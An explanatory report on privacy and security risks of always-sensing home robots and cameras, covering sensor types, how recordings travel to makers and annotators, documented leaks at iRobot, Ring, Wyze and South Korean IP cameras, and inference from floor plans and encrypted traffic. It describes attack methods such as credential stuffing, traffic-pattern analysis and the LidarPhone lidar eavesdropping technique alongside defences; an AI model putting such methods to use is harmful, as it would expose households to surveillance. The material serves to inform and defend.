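# Privacy and security risks of always-sensing robots in private homes

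## What does a home robot sense, and where does the data go?

A home robot is a machine that senses and moves by itself inside a home. The most common kind by far is the robot vacuum. Others include wheeled companions, patrolling cameras, talking toys and the first household humanoids, which can cost as much as a car. Many of these devices are always-sensing, meaning that their cameras, microphones or mapping sensors run, or that someone can switch them on remotely, whenever the device has power. The robots need this sensing to work, but they work in bedrooms and bathrooms, and much of what they sense can travel over Wi-Fi to the maker's servers.

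### The robots people already own

Sales are easier to count than machines in use. In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, puts 2025 sales of consumer robots at almost 34.2 million, up 37% on the year before. That total covers only the suppliers in IFR's sample, so the real one is probably higher. *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC, reports that 32.72 million cleaning robots were shipped in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of them, roughly 24 million, were robot vacuums. The rest mow lawns, wash windows or clean pools, and many of those never enter a bedroom.

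Growth has continued. Makers shipped 7.885 million robot vacuums in the second quarter of 2026, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*, and five companies (Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, Xiaomi and Mova) accounted for 75% of them. Dreame puts its own total to date at more than 11 million units. This concentration matters for security because one maker's robots that connect to the same servers form a fleet, and a serious fault in those servers can affect every home in the fleet.

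Companion robots are a much smaller business. They hold conversations, show a face or a screen, and follow people from room to room. Some mainly carry a camera around the house while the owner is out. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) assigned 97% of the 20.1 million consumer robots sold in 2024 to domestic tasks, leaving about 600,000 for all other purposes. Sales of robots for care at home came to 536. AI toys put a microphone, a speaker and a link to a chatbot inside a doll or a plush animal. Many of them cannot move, which makes them closer to smart speakers than to robots, but they sit in children's rooms and their audio can leave the house by the same route.

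Humanoid robots are still rare in homes. TechNode (2026) estimated that about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than 70% of them for industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. An April analysis by IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) nevertheless suggests that humanoids may be adopted first in the home, and several companies are pursuing that market. The best known is 1X, a California firm that makes a humanoid called NEO. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers ordered 10,000 of them within five days of the launch in October 2025. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In April 2026 the company was still giving priority to its own staff, who were testing the robots in homes, and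 it promised to begin customer deliveries before the end of the year.

Cheaper home robots are coming. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Nori A3, a $1,688 humanoid whose maker planned a second batch of just 100. *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (China Daily, 2026) presents an 88-centimetre robot, light enough to carry in a backpack, as a possible "family member". Other households will hire a humanoid instead of buying one. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that a San Francisco company plans to send humanoids out as a cleaning service, and *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Euronews, 2026) gives a price of €26 an hour. In that arrangement, the company owns the cameras that enter the home.

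None of these humanoids can do housework reliably yet. Figure, another Californian maker, tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots completed 56% of the trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), while a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. A robot that fails at nearly half its chores needs help, which often comes from a person watching through its cameras. The improvement from 9% to 56% largely explains why makers want recordings of people going about their lives.

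### What each sensor is for

A camera lets a vacuum's software tell a rug from a phone cable or pet waste before the brushes get there. Cameras matter even more on a humanoid, which is run by an embodied model, an AI model that takes in sensor data and controls a physical body. A common type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movement. The humanoid NEO has two 8.85-megapixel cameras that run at 90 images a second, with fisheye lenses that cover a very wide angle. Wide lenses help a robot avoid stepping on a cat, but they also capture people the robot is not facing.

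Two cameras side by side also give depth, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. Other robots send out infrared light and time its return, or measure how a projected pattern bends. A robot that moves around needs depth to avoid stairs, and one with hands needs it to reach for a cup. A depth image alone contains no colours or readable text, but the outline of a person getting dressed is still clearly visible.

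Lidar is a laser rangefinder, which on many vacuums spins in a small turret on top. It measures the distance to the walls and furniture all around it, many times a second. Software joins those distances into a floor plan and locates the robot on it, so that the vacuum doesn't clean some patches repeatedly and miss others. Lidar takes no photographs, but it can be put to uses that a vacuum's specification sheet doesn't suggest. *Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy* (Corbett, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which researchers in Singapore and Maryland showed that someone who manipulated a vacuum's sensor could use it to pick up sound through vibrations.

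Home robots have microphones to pick up voice commands. A robot that answers to a spoken name has to process sound all the time to catch it, and usually does this on the device itself. NEO has beam-forming microphones, which pick up the same voice at slightly different moments. Software uses these differences to work out the speaker's direction and suppress noise from elsewhere, so the robot can turn towards the person who called it. The same processing would also help an eavesdropper hear speech clearly from across a room.

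A robot vacuum senses touch through a bumper switch. A humanoid also has touch sensors in its fingertips, because a grip firm enough for a saucepan will break a wine glass. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) treats the hand, with its tactile sensors and force control, as a harder problem than walking. Touch data are probably the least revealing data a home robot collects, at least while it is handling crockery. They could reveal more when the robot touches a person, and NEO's maker has shown it brushing someone's hair.

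Finally, robots track their own location by combining the lidar or camera map with data from wheel counters and motion sensors. Corbett notes that some newer vacuums use GPS. Some robot lawnmowers use satellite positioning to stay inside the garden, while others rely on cameras, lidar or a boundary wire. A year of timestamped positions shows when the household gets up, when the house is empty and which room has recently become a nursery.

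### One recording, from lens to deletion

A humanoid robot clearing the breakfast table might have a child in pyjamas, a visiting aunt and an opened letter from the hospital in front of it.

The robot's cameras produce far too much raw data to send anywhere. Two cameras like NEO's at full resolution and full speed produce about 1.6 billion pixels a second, or 1.6 gigabytes (GB) a second even at one byte per pixel. An on-board computer therefore has to process the images first. It finds the table, the plates and the people, plans the next movement, and overwrites most of the images within moments. 1X advertises this as a strength of NEO, whose built-in computer handles perception and decisions "without heavy cloud computing". At this stage nobody sees the images, as long as nobody has tampered with the robot's software.

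A robot with on-board computing can work without sending video elsewhere, but it may still send it. Robots also automatically send their makers status and sensor data, called telemetry. This includes battery level and error codes, and sometimes maps or images from the moment when something went wrong. If a robot drops a plate at breakfast, for example, engineers may want the recording of the seconds before and after.

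The clip may next appear in the phone app. When an owner checks on the robot, the picture often goes from the robot to the phone through the maker's server, even if the robot and phone are in the same house. Anyone with the account password can see it, which may include a former partner who set up the robot. The aunt can't see it because she has no account. She is a bystander, a person recorded by a device she neither owns nor set up, and probably nobody asked her permission.

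The clip can stay on the company's server for years. Compressed video is small enough to keep in bulk. At 2 megabits a second, an hour of video takes up 0.9 GB, so a robot that records for four hours a day produces 3.6 GB a day, or about 1.3 terabytes (TB) a year. Ten thousand homes with such robots would produce about 13,000 TB a year, an ordinary amount for a large technology company to store. But one home's yearly footage runs to 1,460 hours, which would take a full-time viewer most of a working year to watch. People at the company therefore see only samples, chosen by a person or, more often, a program. Clips in which the robot failed or met something unusual are the most likely to be chosen, and unusual scenes in a home can be embarrassing.

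Employees who need the server for their work can access it, and perhaps so can others whose access nobody has withdrawn. The firm that rents out the storage may also have technical access, and courts or police may demand copies. Outsiders who find a security flaw may get in too. Corbett reports that one software engineer gained access to audio, maps and live camera feeds from around 7,000 DJI Romo vacuums.

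Some employees watch live through the robot's cameras. NEO is designed for teleoperation, in which a distant person controls the robot while seeing through its cameras. Owners can book a session for a chore that the robot does not yet know, and the operator guides it through the task while the robot collects an example to learn from. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that the operator sees and hears what the robot sees and hears. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's head, Bernt Børnich, expected human operators to do most of the work at first, and that buyers would have to agree to let them look into the home so that 1X could collect training data. Owners decide when an operator may take over, and they can have people blurred in the operator's view and mark rooms as no-go zones, features that The Robot Report also lists. BGR adds that owners can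 opt out of some data collection and sharing, though Børnich argues that the product cannot improve without customers' data.

From the server, the breakfast clip may go to a contractor for annotation, in which people label images or recordings so that a model can learn from them. A worker draws boxes around the cup and the child and labels each one. The worker may be in another country and work for a firm the household has never heard of. Images have leaked around this stage before. Corbett describes pictures of a woman on the toilet, taken by a vacuum in an iRobot development test, that ended up in a private Facebook group. iRobot maintains that the user had consented to the collection and sharing.

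The labeled clip joins a training set with many thousands of others. Researchers may copy the set for each new experiment. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in response to the clip, though the model does not store the clip as a file. The company may then install the model on its whole fleet of robots.

A recording becomes harder to delete as copies spread from the company's servers to contractors and training sets. Pressing "delete" in the app removes the recording from the owner's view. Whether the company also deletes the server copy, backups, contractors' copies and copies in old training sets depends on the systems it has built and what its contracts require. Removing a recording's influence from a trained model is harder still, because there is no separate file to erase. A visitor who was recorded would have to find out that the recording exists before asking for its deletion.

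### What a moving machine adds

Most of this chain also exists for a doorbell camera or a smart speaker, but a household has less control over a robot at the start, when it collects the data. The owner of a fixed camera chooses where to put it, and everyone can learn which area it covers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, point out that a mobile robot can enter or pass close to places where people do not want to be seen or heard. In one of their scenarios, a woman dictates reminders aloud at night, including one about balloons for a surprise party, while the robot rolls down the hallway to collect the rubbish with its long-range microphones on. She wants the robot to hear her, but the same microphones could also pick up a quarrel that she would not want it to hear.

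Li and colleagues presented such scenes to 36 people from 15 households, aged 3 to 67, in a laboratory that resembled a living room. The participants knew that a researcher controlled the robot, a wheeled companion called Temi, and could ask for it to act out their ideas. They did not trust robots or their makers to respect the privacy of everyone in a household. They proposed closing rooms to the robot at certain hours and giving it a place to wait between tasks, among other ideas. The study cannot show how common these worries are, because it included only 15 households, nearly all with a university-educated adult. The participants also had not lived with the robot long-term. The study is more useful as a catalogue of what goes wrong when several people share one robot.

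Hands also let a robot record places that a vacuum cannot reach. A closed door stops a vacuum, but NEO opens doors for guests and fetches objects, and 1X has shown it opening a sliding door, so a closed door may not keep it from recording a room. A robot that can put away laundry can also see into the drawer. The remaining barrier is a no-go zone set in software, which works only as long as the software is sound and the person in control of the robot cannot change it.

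An intruder with access to a camera feed can watch and, at worst, talk through the speaker, while one who controls a humanoid robot could in principle unlock a door, turn on a stove or knock someone over. Privacy and physical safety, which are fairly separate subjects for a smart speaker, then depend on the same login.

### Who you are and what you may open

A login involves authentication, which confirms who a user or device is, and authorisation, which determines what that user or device may see or control. Authentication can succeed while authorisation fails. Suppose a hotel clerk checks each guest's passport before handing over a key card, but the hotel has programmed every card to open every room. The clerk has authenticated the guests properly, but authorisation has failed because any guest can enter any other guest's room without forging a passport or stealing a key.

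If a robot maker's server checks that a customer has logged in but not whose robot they are asking about, any customer can get data from any robot in the fleet. A longer password will not protect other households, because the intruder is using their own valid account. Owners cannot see the fault from home, and only the maker can repair it. Bad authentication tends to expose one household at a time, when somebody guesses or reuses its password, and a better password does help against that.

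The distinction between authentication and authorisation also applies among legitimate users. A family that shares one login has some authentication but almost no authorisation, so a teenager can replay a parent's phone call if the robot recorded it. Li and colleagues recommend separate profiles, with stored recordings open only to the people they concern, such as those who appear in the video. Likewise, a remote operator who signs in with a genuine staff account should be able to reach only the robot whose owner booked the session, and only for the length of that session.

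## How have images and recordings from inside homes leaked?

Recordings from inside homes have reached the wrong people in three main ways. Workers paid to handle recordings passed them on or watched them for their own reasons. A faulty server showed customers the inside of other customers' homes. Strangers logged in with passwords that owners had reused or that were easy to guess. Only some of these cases involve robots, and the rest involve fixed cameras. But camera makers rely on the same kinds of accounts, servers and contractors as robot makers, and regulators and police have documented the camera makers' failures in detail.

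### People paid to look

The best-known leak from a home robot began in 2020, when iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, was developing its J7 series. iRobot needed pictures of real floors to train the J7 to recognise obstacles in its camera images. Employees and paid volunteers ran modified test vacuums at home, and the vacuums sent images to iRobot's servers. According to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), the company shared about two million images with Scale AI, a firm that hires contract workers around the world to annotate data.

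Some of those workers, who were in Venezuela, posted screenshots from their tasks in private Facebook and Discord groups, and reporters later obtained 15 of them. One is the picture of the woman on the toilet. Her face is blocked in the main image but visible in the smaller shots underneath. Another shows a boy of eight or nine lying on a hallway floor opposite the robot, with his face in full view. The others show rooms, with labels such as "tv" on the objects.

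The workers do not seem to have meant any harm. Eileen Guo, the reporter who investigated the leak, explained in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that they were asking one another how to identify strange shapes in homes very unlike those in Venezuela. Guo also noticed that the toilet picture came with instructions not to tag it because it was there only for context. The workers had therefore received an image that nobody needed them to label.

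When reporters contacted iRobot in the autumn of 2022, the company confirmed that its devices had taken the pictures, and it soon ended its contract with Scale AI. Both companies said that sharing the images broke their agreements, and Scale AI said the workers had also broken theirs. iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, wrote in a LinkedIn post, *Building Smart Robots Requires Responsible Development*, that the images came from development robots, whose hardware and software differ from those of any Roomba on sale. Each had a neon green sticker warning of video recording, and only employees and paid data collectors used them, after acknowledging how the company would collect the data. iRobot also told Marketplace that the J-series vacuums it sells immediately delete any image in which they detect a person. Guo accepted that the images did not come from customers, and called this "a little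 bit of a relief".

iRobot's public assurances had always been about customers' robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot CEO Colin Angle on Privacy and Robots in the Home* (2017), Angle was asked about the Roomba 980, a model then on sale, and replied that "none of the images ever leave the robot". When Amazon announced in 2022 that it would buy iRobot, iRobot told the magazine that the views in the interview still held. By then, test robots had sent images out of homes in bulk. By the end of 2022, the 2017 answer no longer fit every customer's robot either, because J7 owners could choose to submit images for future training.

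In January 2023, MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* reported objections from nearly a dozen testers who had collected data for iRobot between 2019 and 2022. Half a dozen of them supplied similar versions of the company's main test agreement, which allowed iRobot to use text, video, images and audio for purposes that included "internal training, including machine learning and object detection". The agreements that testers shared contained no explicit statement that other people would look at the images.

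Someone who knows how companies train image software would guess that people label the images. One tester, who works in IT for a bank, did guess this and thought the disclosure responsible, though he added that he was "not an average internet user". Others assumed that staff would look only when the software got confused or something went wrong. Several American testers had no idea that their data would go abroad. Some admitted that they had skimmed the agreement, and one, who received a $30 gift card for three months of daily recording, said he had mainly wanted a free product. But testers would not have learned much about who would see the images by reading more carefully. Even the bank's IT worker objected to a system in which a contractor could export the data.

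iRobot replied that the agreement covered many kinds of test, and that tests which collected images for annotation had their own specific terms. It also said it could not be sure that the people who came forward had taken part in the work behind the leak. Publishing the specific terms would have gone a long way towards settling the dispute. The company had already refused to show reporters its consent agreements, citing legal reasons.

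Even a clearer consent form would not have obtained consent from the rest of the household. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a US privacy group, pointed out that one tester's signature counted as consent for everyone in the home. iRobot's agreement encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any space where the robot worked, which is hard for a family to do when the vacuum runs several times a week.

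Accounts also differ on whom iRobot warned afterwards. Guo understood that it had informed 15 people, but Angle wrote in his post of alerting "the employee and other data collector". Angle's smaller number fits the pictures better, since only two of the 15 pictures are known to show a person. The testers who came forward had received no notice. One of them, an engineer who had tested more than 50 products, compared this with a shop that loses customers' card details and tells only the people whose details have already turned up.

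Staff at Ring, a camera company that Amazon bought in 2018, had much wider access, and the videos came from the homes of paying customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) that before September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. It also alleged that until July 2017 they could download and share the videos freely.

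Between June and August 2017, according to the complaint, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, both customers and colleagues. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and often watched for an hour or more a day. A female colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who at first called it normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor passed the report on only after seeing that the man was choosing "pretty girls", and Ring then dismissed him.

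Ring narrowed employees' access to customers' videos in stages, and the FTC alleged further abuses during this period. In January 2018, a male employee watched a female co-worker's stored videos without permission. That May, an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's recordings. A whistleblower later reported that a former employee had handed out Ring devices and secretly watched the people who used them. In February 2019, Ring changed its rules so that most staff needed a customer's consent to see private video.

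Ring (2023) disagreed with the allegations, denied breaking the law, and said it had addressed these matters on its own well before the FTC's inquiry began. The company settled the case. Its notice to customers, which the New York radio station WIBX 950 reproduced, referred to "a limited number of employees" who no longer worked there. The station took the notice as an admission, although the wording describes what the FTC alleged. The number of employees involved is uncertain. The FTC alleged that Ring had no adequate means of detecting misuse before February 2019, so the known cases are the ones that somebody happened to report.

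Ring also used recordings to train its software, and the FTC's objection resembles that of the Roomba testers. The agency alleged that until December 2017, Ring's terms mentioned using recordings for "product improvement and development" without telling customers that employees and contractors might watch them. Roomba testers at least knew they were helping to develop a product, while a Ring customer with a camera over a cot had no particular reason to think so.

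### Another family's camera in the app

Wyze, an American maker of inexpensive cameras, hosts its servers on Amazon Web Services. An outage there cut off Wyze's cameras for several hours early on 16 February 2024. As the cameras came back, some customers opened the app and found pictures from homes they did not recognise. The failure did not involve a dishonest employee or an intruder.

Wyze explained the cause in an email to customers, *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024). The company had recently added another firm's caching software, which stores recent answers so that a server doesn't have to look them up each time. The stored data included which camera belonged to which user. When all the cameras reconnected at once, the caching software became overloaded and mixed up the ID numbers for devices and users. The server then attached some pictures to the wrong accounts.

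Authentication worked, because every customer involved had logged in properly, but authorisation failed because the server checked permissions against a scrambled list. About 13,000 users received thumbnails (small still images) from other people's cameras, and 1,504 tapped on them. Most taps only enlarged the picture, but some may have opened a recorded video.

Wyze's first count was 14, according to the security firm Malwarebytes, which noted that complaints on Reddit and Wyze's own forum already pointed to many more. SC Media's *Wyze breach prompts widespread unauthorized security cam footage access* reports that more than 99% of users were unaffected. If 13,000 people are less than 1% of users, Wyze has over 1.3 million, so even a small percentage can mean many people when one company's servers handle so many homes. The 13,000 are the people who received pictures. The number of households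 shown in those pictures could be larger or smaller, and it matters more to the people in them.

Wyze removed the part of the app that showed the pictures and added a further check before anyone can open a video. It also stopped using the cache to decide who owns which camera until it could find software that had passed tests under extreme load. When the fault occurred, the company already had a security team, paid outsiders who reported flaws, and was undergoing outside audits, but none of these caught the error, which appeared only when the cameras all reconnected at once.

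Robot owners have since faced a similar exposure. In February 2026, DJI sent out automatic patches for a flaw that had let an engineer access thousands of its Romo vacuums (Tatar, 2026, *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*).

### Strangers with the right password

On the evening of 4 December 2019, an eight-year-old girl in Nesbit, Mississippi, heard strange music in the bedroom she shared with her two sisters. When she went in to look, a man greeted her through the family's Ring camera, which her parents had installed four days earlier. BuzzFeed News reported that he repeatedly shouted a racial slur at her and that the intrusion lasted nearly ten minutes. He also told her he was Santa Claus, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Ring hacker accessed camera in child's room*.

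That month Ring told Good Morning America that intruders had taken usernames and passwords from a service unconnected with Ring and reused them on Ring accounts. This technique, known as credential stuffing, works because many people use the same password for several accounts, so a breach at a shop or a forum can give intruders access to a camera. Intruders also used programs that guessed passwords repeatedly until one worked.

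The FTC agreed about the method but blamed Ring for letting it succeed. Ring had already suffered attacks of this kind in 2017 and 2018. Between September 2017 and April 2019, outside researchers warned Ring in four reports that its login pages were vulnerable to such attacks, and one researcher guessed his own password after 1,000 tries without anyone noticing. Ring accepted passwords as simple as "abcd1234". In May 2019 it began to offer two-factor authentication, which requires a password and something else, such as a code sent to a phone. Ring left this optional and did little to promote it, and fewer than 2% of customers adopted it that year.

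According to the complaint, intruders had working logins for the accounts of about 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020. In at least 910 of those accounts, linked to about 1,250 devices, the intruders went further, for example by watching stored or live video. About 500 of these devices were indoor models. Such models make up only a small part of Ring's range, which suggests that the intruders were looking for people at home. In at least 20 cases, they kept their access for more than a month.

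Some intruders spoke to the people in the homes. One sexually propositioned and threatened an 87-year-old woman in an assisted-living home, and another demanded a Bitcoin ransom from a family. One girl became so afraid of her bedroom that she needed therapy. The problem continued after 2020. KrebsOnSecurity's *Hacked Ring Cams Used to Record Swatting Victims* (2022) connects reused passwords with swatting, a hoax in which someone makes a false emergency call to send armed police to a victim's home. The people who arranged these raids recorded them through the victims' own cameras.

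In the largest recent case, South Korean police announced on 30 November 2025 that they had arrested four suspects over break-ins at about 120,000 internet-connected cameras in homes and businesses. The Asia Business Daily's *120,000 IP Cameras Hacked and Footage Sold* (2025) reports that one suspect broke into about 63,000 cameras, made 545 illegal videos and sold them to foreign websites for cryptocurrency worth about 35 million won. Another broke into about 70,000 cameras and earned about 18 million won from 648 videos. The other two broke into 15,000 and 136 cameras, and kept footage but did not sell it.

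Those counts add up to about 148,000, well over the police total. The suspects may have broken into some of the same cameras without knowing it, since the police do not believe they worked together, according to Financial News' *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (2025). If so, some badly protected cameras may have had several intruders at once. The two sellers took in only about 53 million won for 1,193 videos, or roughly $30 per video.

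The cameras hacked in South Korea were in private apartments, karaoke rooms, Pilates studios and a gynaecological clinic, according to Adnkronos' *South Korea, over 120,000 private cameras hacked to produce ‘hot’ videos* (2025). NDTV's *Over 1.2 Lakh CCTVs Hacked In South Korea For Sexual Content Creation* attributes the break-ins to weak points such as easily guessed or default passwords, and reports that the suspects targeted cheaper models. A default password is set at the factory and offers no protection if every unit of a model shares it. Jo (2025), in *How IP cameras become South Korea’s quiet privacy risk*, also blames loose rules. According to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025), South Koreans had worried for years about cameras that strangers hide in public toilets and motel rooms. In this case, the victims had bought the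 cameras themselves or visited a business that had.

Most of the people filmed may never learn of the hacking. Telegrafi's *Over 120,000 home and business cameras hacked in South Korea* reports that police had notified dozens of victims, a tiny number compared with the cameras involved. A patient filmed at a clinic has no account with the camera's maker, so would not receive any warning email the maker sent.

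### What each leak required

| Case | What the viewer needed | What the owner or tester could have done |
|---|---|---|
| iRobot test images, 2020 | A labelling job | Refuse the test, or keep people away from the robot |
| Ring staff, from 2017 | A job at Ring or with its contractor | Keep the camera out of private rooms |
| Wyze, 2024 | An ordinary account and a server fault | Keep the camera out of private rooms |
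| Ring intrusions, 2019–2020 | A reused or guessable password | Choose a password used nowhere else; turn on two-factor login once Ring offered it |
| South Korea, announced 2025 | Usually a simple or default password | Replace the password with a strong one |

The Wyze case is the only one in the table that plainly depended on a software error. The labellers and the Ring employees used access that their employers had given them, so ordinary security testing can miss the problem. Mozilla's *iRobot Roombas* quotes a security review of the Roomba i3 that found "no issues of any kind". The reviewers may well have been right about that vacuum, but testing whether outsiders can break into a robot doesn't show what a contractor can do with a screenshot.

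The password cases fall in between, because the login pages worked as designed but accepted correct passwords from the wrong people. Owners could have protected themselves, but Ring's 2% figure shows how few people take up an optional defence. A company can protect far more homes by requiring a second login step, refusing passwords that have already leaked and blocking rapid guessing. The FTC described such measures as readily available and fairly cheap.

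Owners could defend against incidents like the Ring staff and Wyze cases by keeping the device out of private rooms, but that is little help with a robot vacuum that has to clean the bedroom.

Companies were also poor at finding these leaks themselves. Reporters told iRobot about the Venezuelan screenshots, a colleague reported the Ring employee, and customers told Wyze about the mixed-up pictures. Other leaks have probably gone unnoticed. MIT Technology Review interviewed annotators and researchers who study their work, and concluded that the 15 Roomba images were unlikely to be the only ones to have leaked online.

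## What do floor plans and sensor logs reveal, and who has sought them?

Besides images, robot vacuums produce floor plans, records of cleaning times, and network traffic. Researchers have inferred personal details from this data, although it looks harmless compared with a photograph taken in a bathroom. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have also examined the ownership of one company's floor plans.

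### Building the map

A robot in an unfamiliar home needs a map to work out where it is, but it needs to know where it is to draw the map. It solves this by doing both at once and using each to correct the other, which engineers call simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM.

A robot vacuum usually treats its starting point, often the dock, as zero and measures the distance to everything around it. In principle, a lidar can do this by timing a laser pulse. A pulse takes 20 nanoseconds to return from a wall three metres away, but locating the wall to the nearest centimetre means timing the pulse to less than a tenth of a nanosecond, which takes expensive electronics. Sami, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner*, explain that the cheap lidars in vacuums use angles instead, since light returns from a near wall at a different angle than from a far one. The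 Roborock vacuum they tested took 360 readings per turn and turned five times a second, for 1,800 readings a second.

As the robot moves, its wheel counters give a rough idea of how far it has gone, but wheels slip on rugs and small errors add up. A heading that is wrong by one degree puts the robot 17 centimetres off course after ten metres. To correct this, the software shifts and rotates the newest scan until its walls line up with those already on the map. The best fit shows where the robot is, and the software adds any new surfaces to the map. When the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, the software can measure how far its estimate has drifted and spread the correction back along the route.

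A robot can map a home with a camera instead of lidar. iRobot's Colin Angle told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that the Roomba 980 picked out visually distinctive landmarks, recognised them later, and built a flat map from them.

The saved map is typically a grid in which each square is marked as floor, obstacle or unexplored. Mapping a 100-square-metre home in five-centimetre squares takes 40,000 of them. At one byte per square, the maps of a million such homes would take up 40 GB and fit on a phone. Makers therefore have even less reason to delete maps to save space than they have with video.

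Owners add room names, no-go zones and a cleaning schedule to the grid. Many apps also log past runs, with the start time and the area covered. Furniture shows up even if nobody labels it. In a Roborock map that Sami and colleagues reproduce, the four legs of a desk are easy to spot.

### What somebody could infer

A map drawn to scale directly gives the size of the home, while other details take a little more work to infer. *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee, 2024) describes a 2019 security analysis of vacuums made by Neato, which had protected its data poorly. From those data, the analysts worked out owners' daily schedules, the size of their homes, whether they had pets and how many people lived there.

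SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, argues that home data could reveal a person's finances, health, religion and shopping habits. SOMO did not test this claim, but it is plausible. For example, a large floor area at a known address suggests a high income, though in many countries anyone can already look up what a house sold for.

| Inference | What it would rest on | Evidence |
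|---|---|---|
| Size of the home | The map's scale | Measured directly; also found in the Neato data |
| Daily schedule, pets, number of residents | The vacuum's stored data | Found in the Neato data, for one maker |
| What a room is for | Its furniture, or the name the owner typed | Angle thought furniture would usually be enough, though never always right |
| Hours away | Cleaning times | Mostly conjecture, since people also clean while they are in |
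| Likely income | Floor area and address | Conjecture |
| A nursery | A cot's outline, or a renamed room | Conjecture, unless the owner typed "nursery" |
| A disability aid | A ramp, a hospital bed, unusually wide clear paths | Conjecture |

These guesses become stronger if a company can compare maps over time or combine them with purchase records and an address. Amazon's critics worried more about that combination than about the map alone.

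### Activity that shows through encryption

Ulsmåg and colleagues' own experiment used neither a map nor the contents of the robot's messages. Most robot vacuums now encrypt what they send, but encryption hides only the contents. An observer can still read each message's header, which contains delivery information, and see the message's size and when it was sent.

The researchers ran one Roomba i7 in a home in Oslo for a month, then left it alone for two weeks to record its background traffic. They then triggered six events, ten times each. Four were cleaning runs started by a schedule, by an automation (such as one triggered when the owner's phone left the house), from the app, or with the button on the robot. The other two were using the app and taking out the dust bin. The researchers looked for traffic patterns that appeared every time an event was triggered. They then moved the robot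 to a home in Drammen with a different size and layout and repeated all 60 trials to see whether the Oslo patterns still identified the events.

The patterns identified all ten scheduled cleanings and all ten uses of the app, with no false matches, and seven of the ten bin removals. The pattern for automatic cleaning identified six out of ten but also matched ten other events, so most of its matches were wrong. The patterns for cleaning started from the app or the button identified none.

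A burglar would most want to recognise cleaning that starts when a phone leaves the house, but the method's false alarms occurred when detecting this type of cleaning. Scheduled cleaning reveals less about whether anyone is home. The method's success in detecting bin removal is more revealing, because someone has to be next to the robot to remove the bin.

The observer also needed access to the home's internet connection. The researchers recorded traffic roughly where an internet provider or someone who had taken over the router could see it, and they had already separated the robot's traffic from everything else in the house. They used a single robot, and several patterns failed after one move, so a software update might well spoil the rest. An observer with the same model could presumably learn new ones. Help Net Security's *How neighbors could spy on smart homes* describes a test that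 didn't require access to the internet connection. A researcher listened to encrypted wireless traffic over several days without decrypting it, and could tell when a vacuum began to clean.

Intruders have not always needed such indirect methods, because faults at DJI and Shark exposed stored maps outright.

### Speech from a laser

Sound makes nearby objects vibrate slightly, and a vibrating surface changes the laser light it reflects. Laser microphones have long used this effect on window panes. Sami and colleagues used a vacuum's lidar in a similar but much cruder way, in an attack they called LidarPhone.

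The attack worked only if the attacker already controlled the robot and could read its raw sensor data. The lidar also had to stop turning, because a spinning one returns to the same spot only five times a second. The researchers added hardware to their test robot to stop the lidar, though they say a real attacker would not have to. In the main test, a loudspeaker 20 centimetres from a rubbish bin played sound at a fairly loud 70 decibels, and the lidar read the vibrations of the bin's plastic bag. For spoken digits, the researchers also assumed that the attacker had recordings of the victim's voice to train the software on.

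Under those conditions the software identified spoken digits correctly 91% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. It used the opening music to identify which of ten American news programmes was playing, with about 90% accuracy. It distinguished men's voices from women's 96% of the time and identified which of ten people was speaking 67.5% of the time. The researchers collected more than 30,000 utterances, totalling over 19 hours of audio.

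The 91% success rate is per digit, so long numbers are harder to recover in full. If the errors are independent, the software would get all nine digits of a US social security number right about 43% of the time, and all sixteen digits of a bank card about 22% of the time. Accuracy fell to 57% when the speakers had no subwoofer, and to 48% when the laser pointed at glossy cardboard instead of the bin. Even a stationary lidar takes too few readings to capture intelligible speech, so the software can't transcribe a conversation and can only choose from a short list of expected words.

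LidarPhone matters more for owners who chose a vacuum without a microphone, because an attacker with this much control over a vacuum that has one would use it instead. Sami and colleagues suggested that makers add a hardware lock that cuts the laser when the lidar turns too slowly, and make the brightness readings coarser. The lock would be the stronger fix, since an intruder could not switch it off through software.

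### The 2017 interview and the Amazon bid

Companies can ask a robot's maker for its customers' floor plans. In July 2017, after interviewing Angle, Reuters reported that iRobot might sell its maps to Amazon, Apple or Google within a couple of years. Many owners were alarmed. MacRumors (2017) reported the company's response a few days later, "iRobot will never sell your data", and a letter in which Angle wrote that the customer should control the information. According to MIT Technology Review, Reuters amended its story after iRobot explained that it would give map data to some companies for free.

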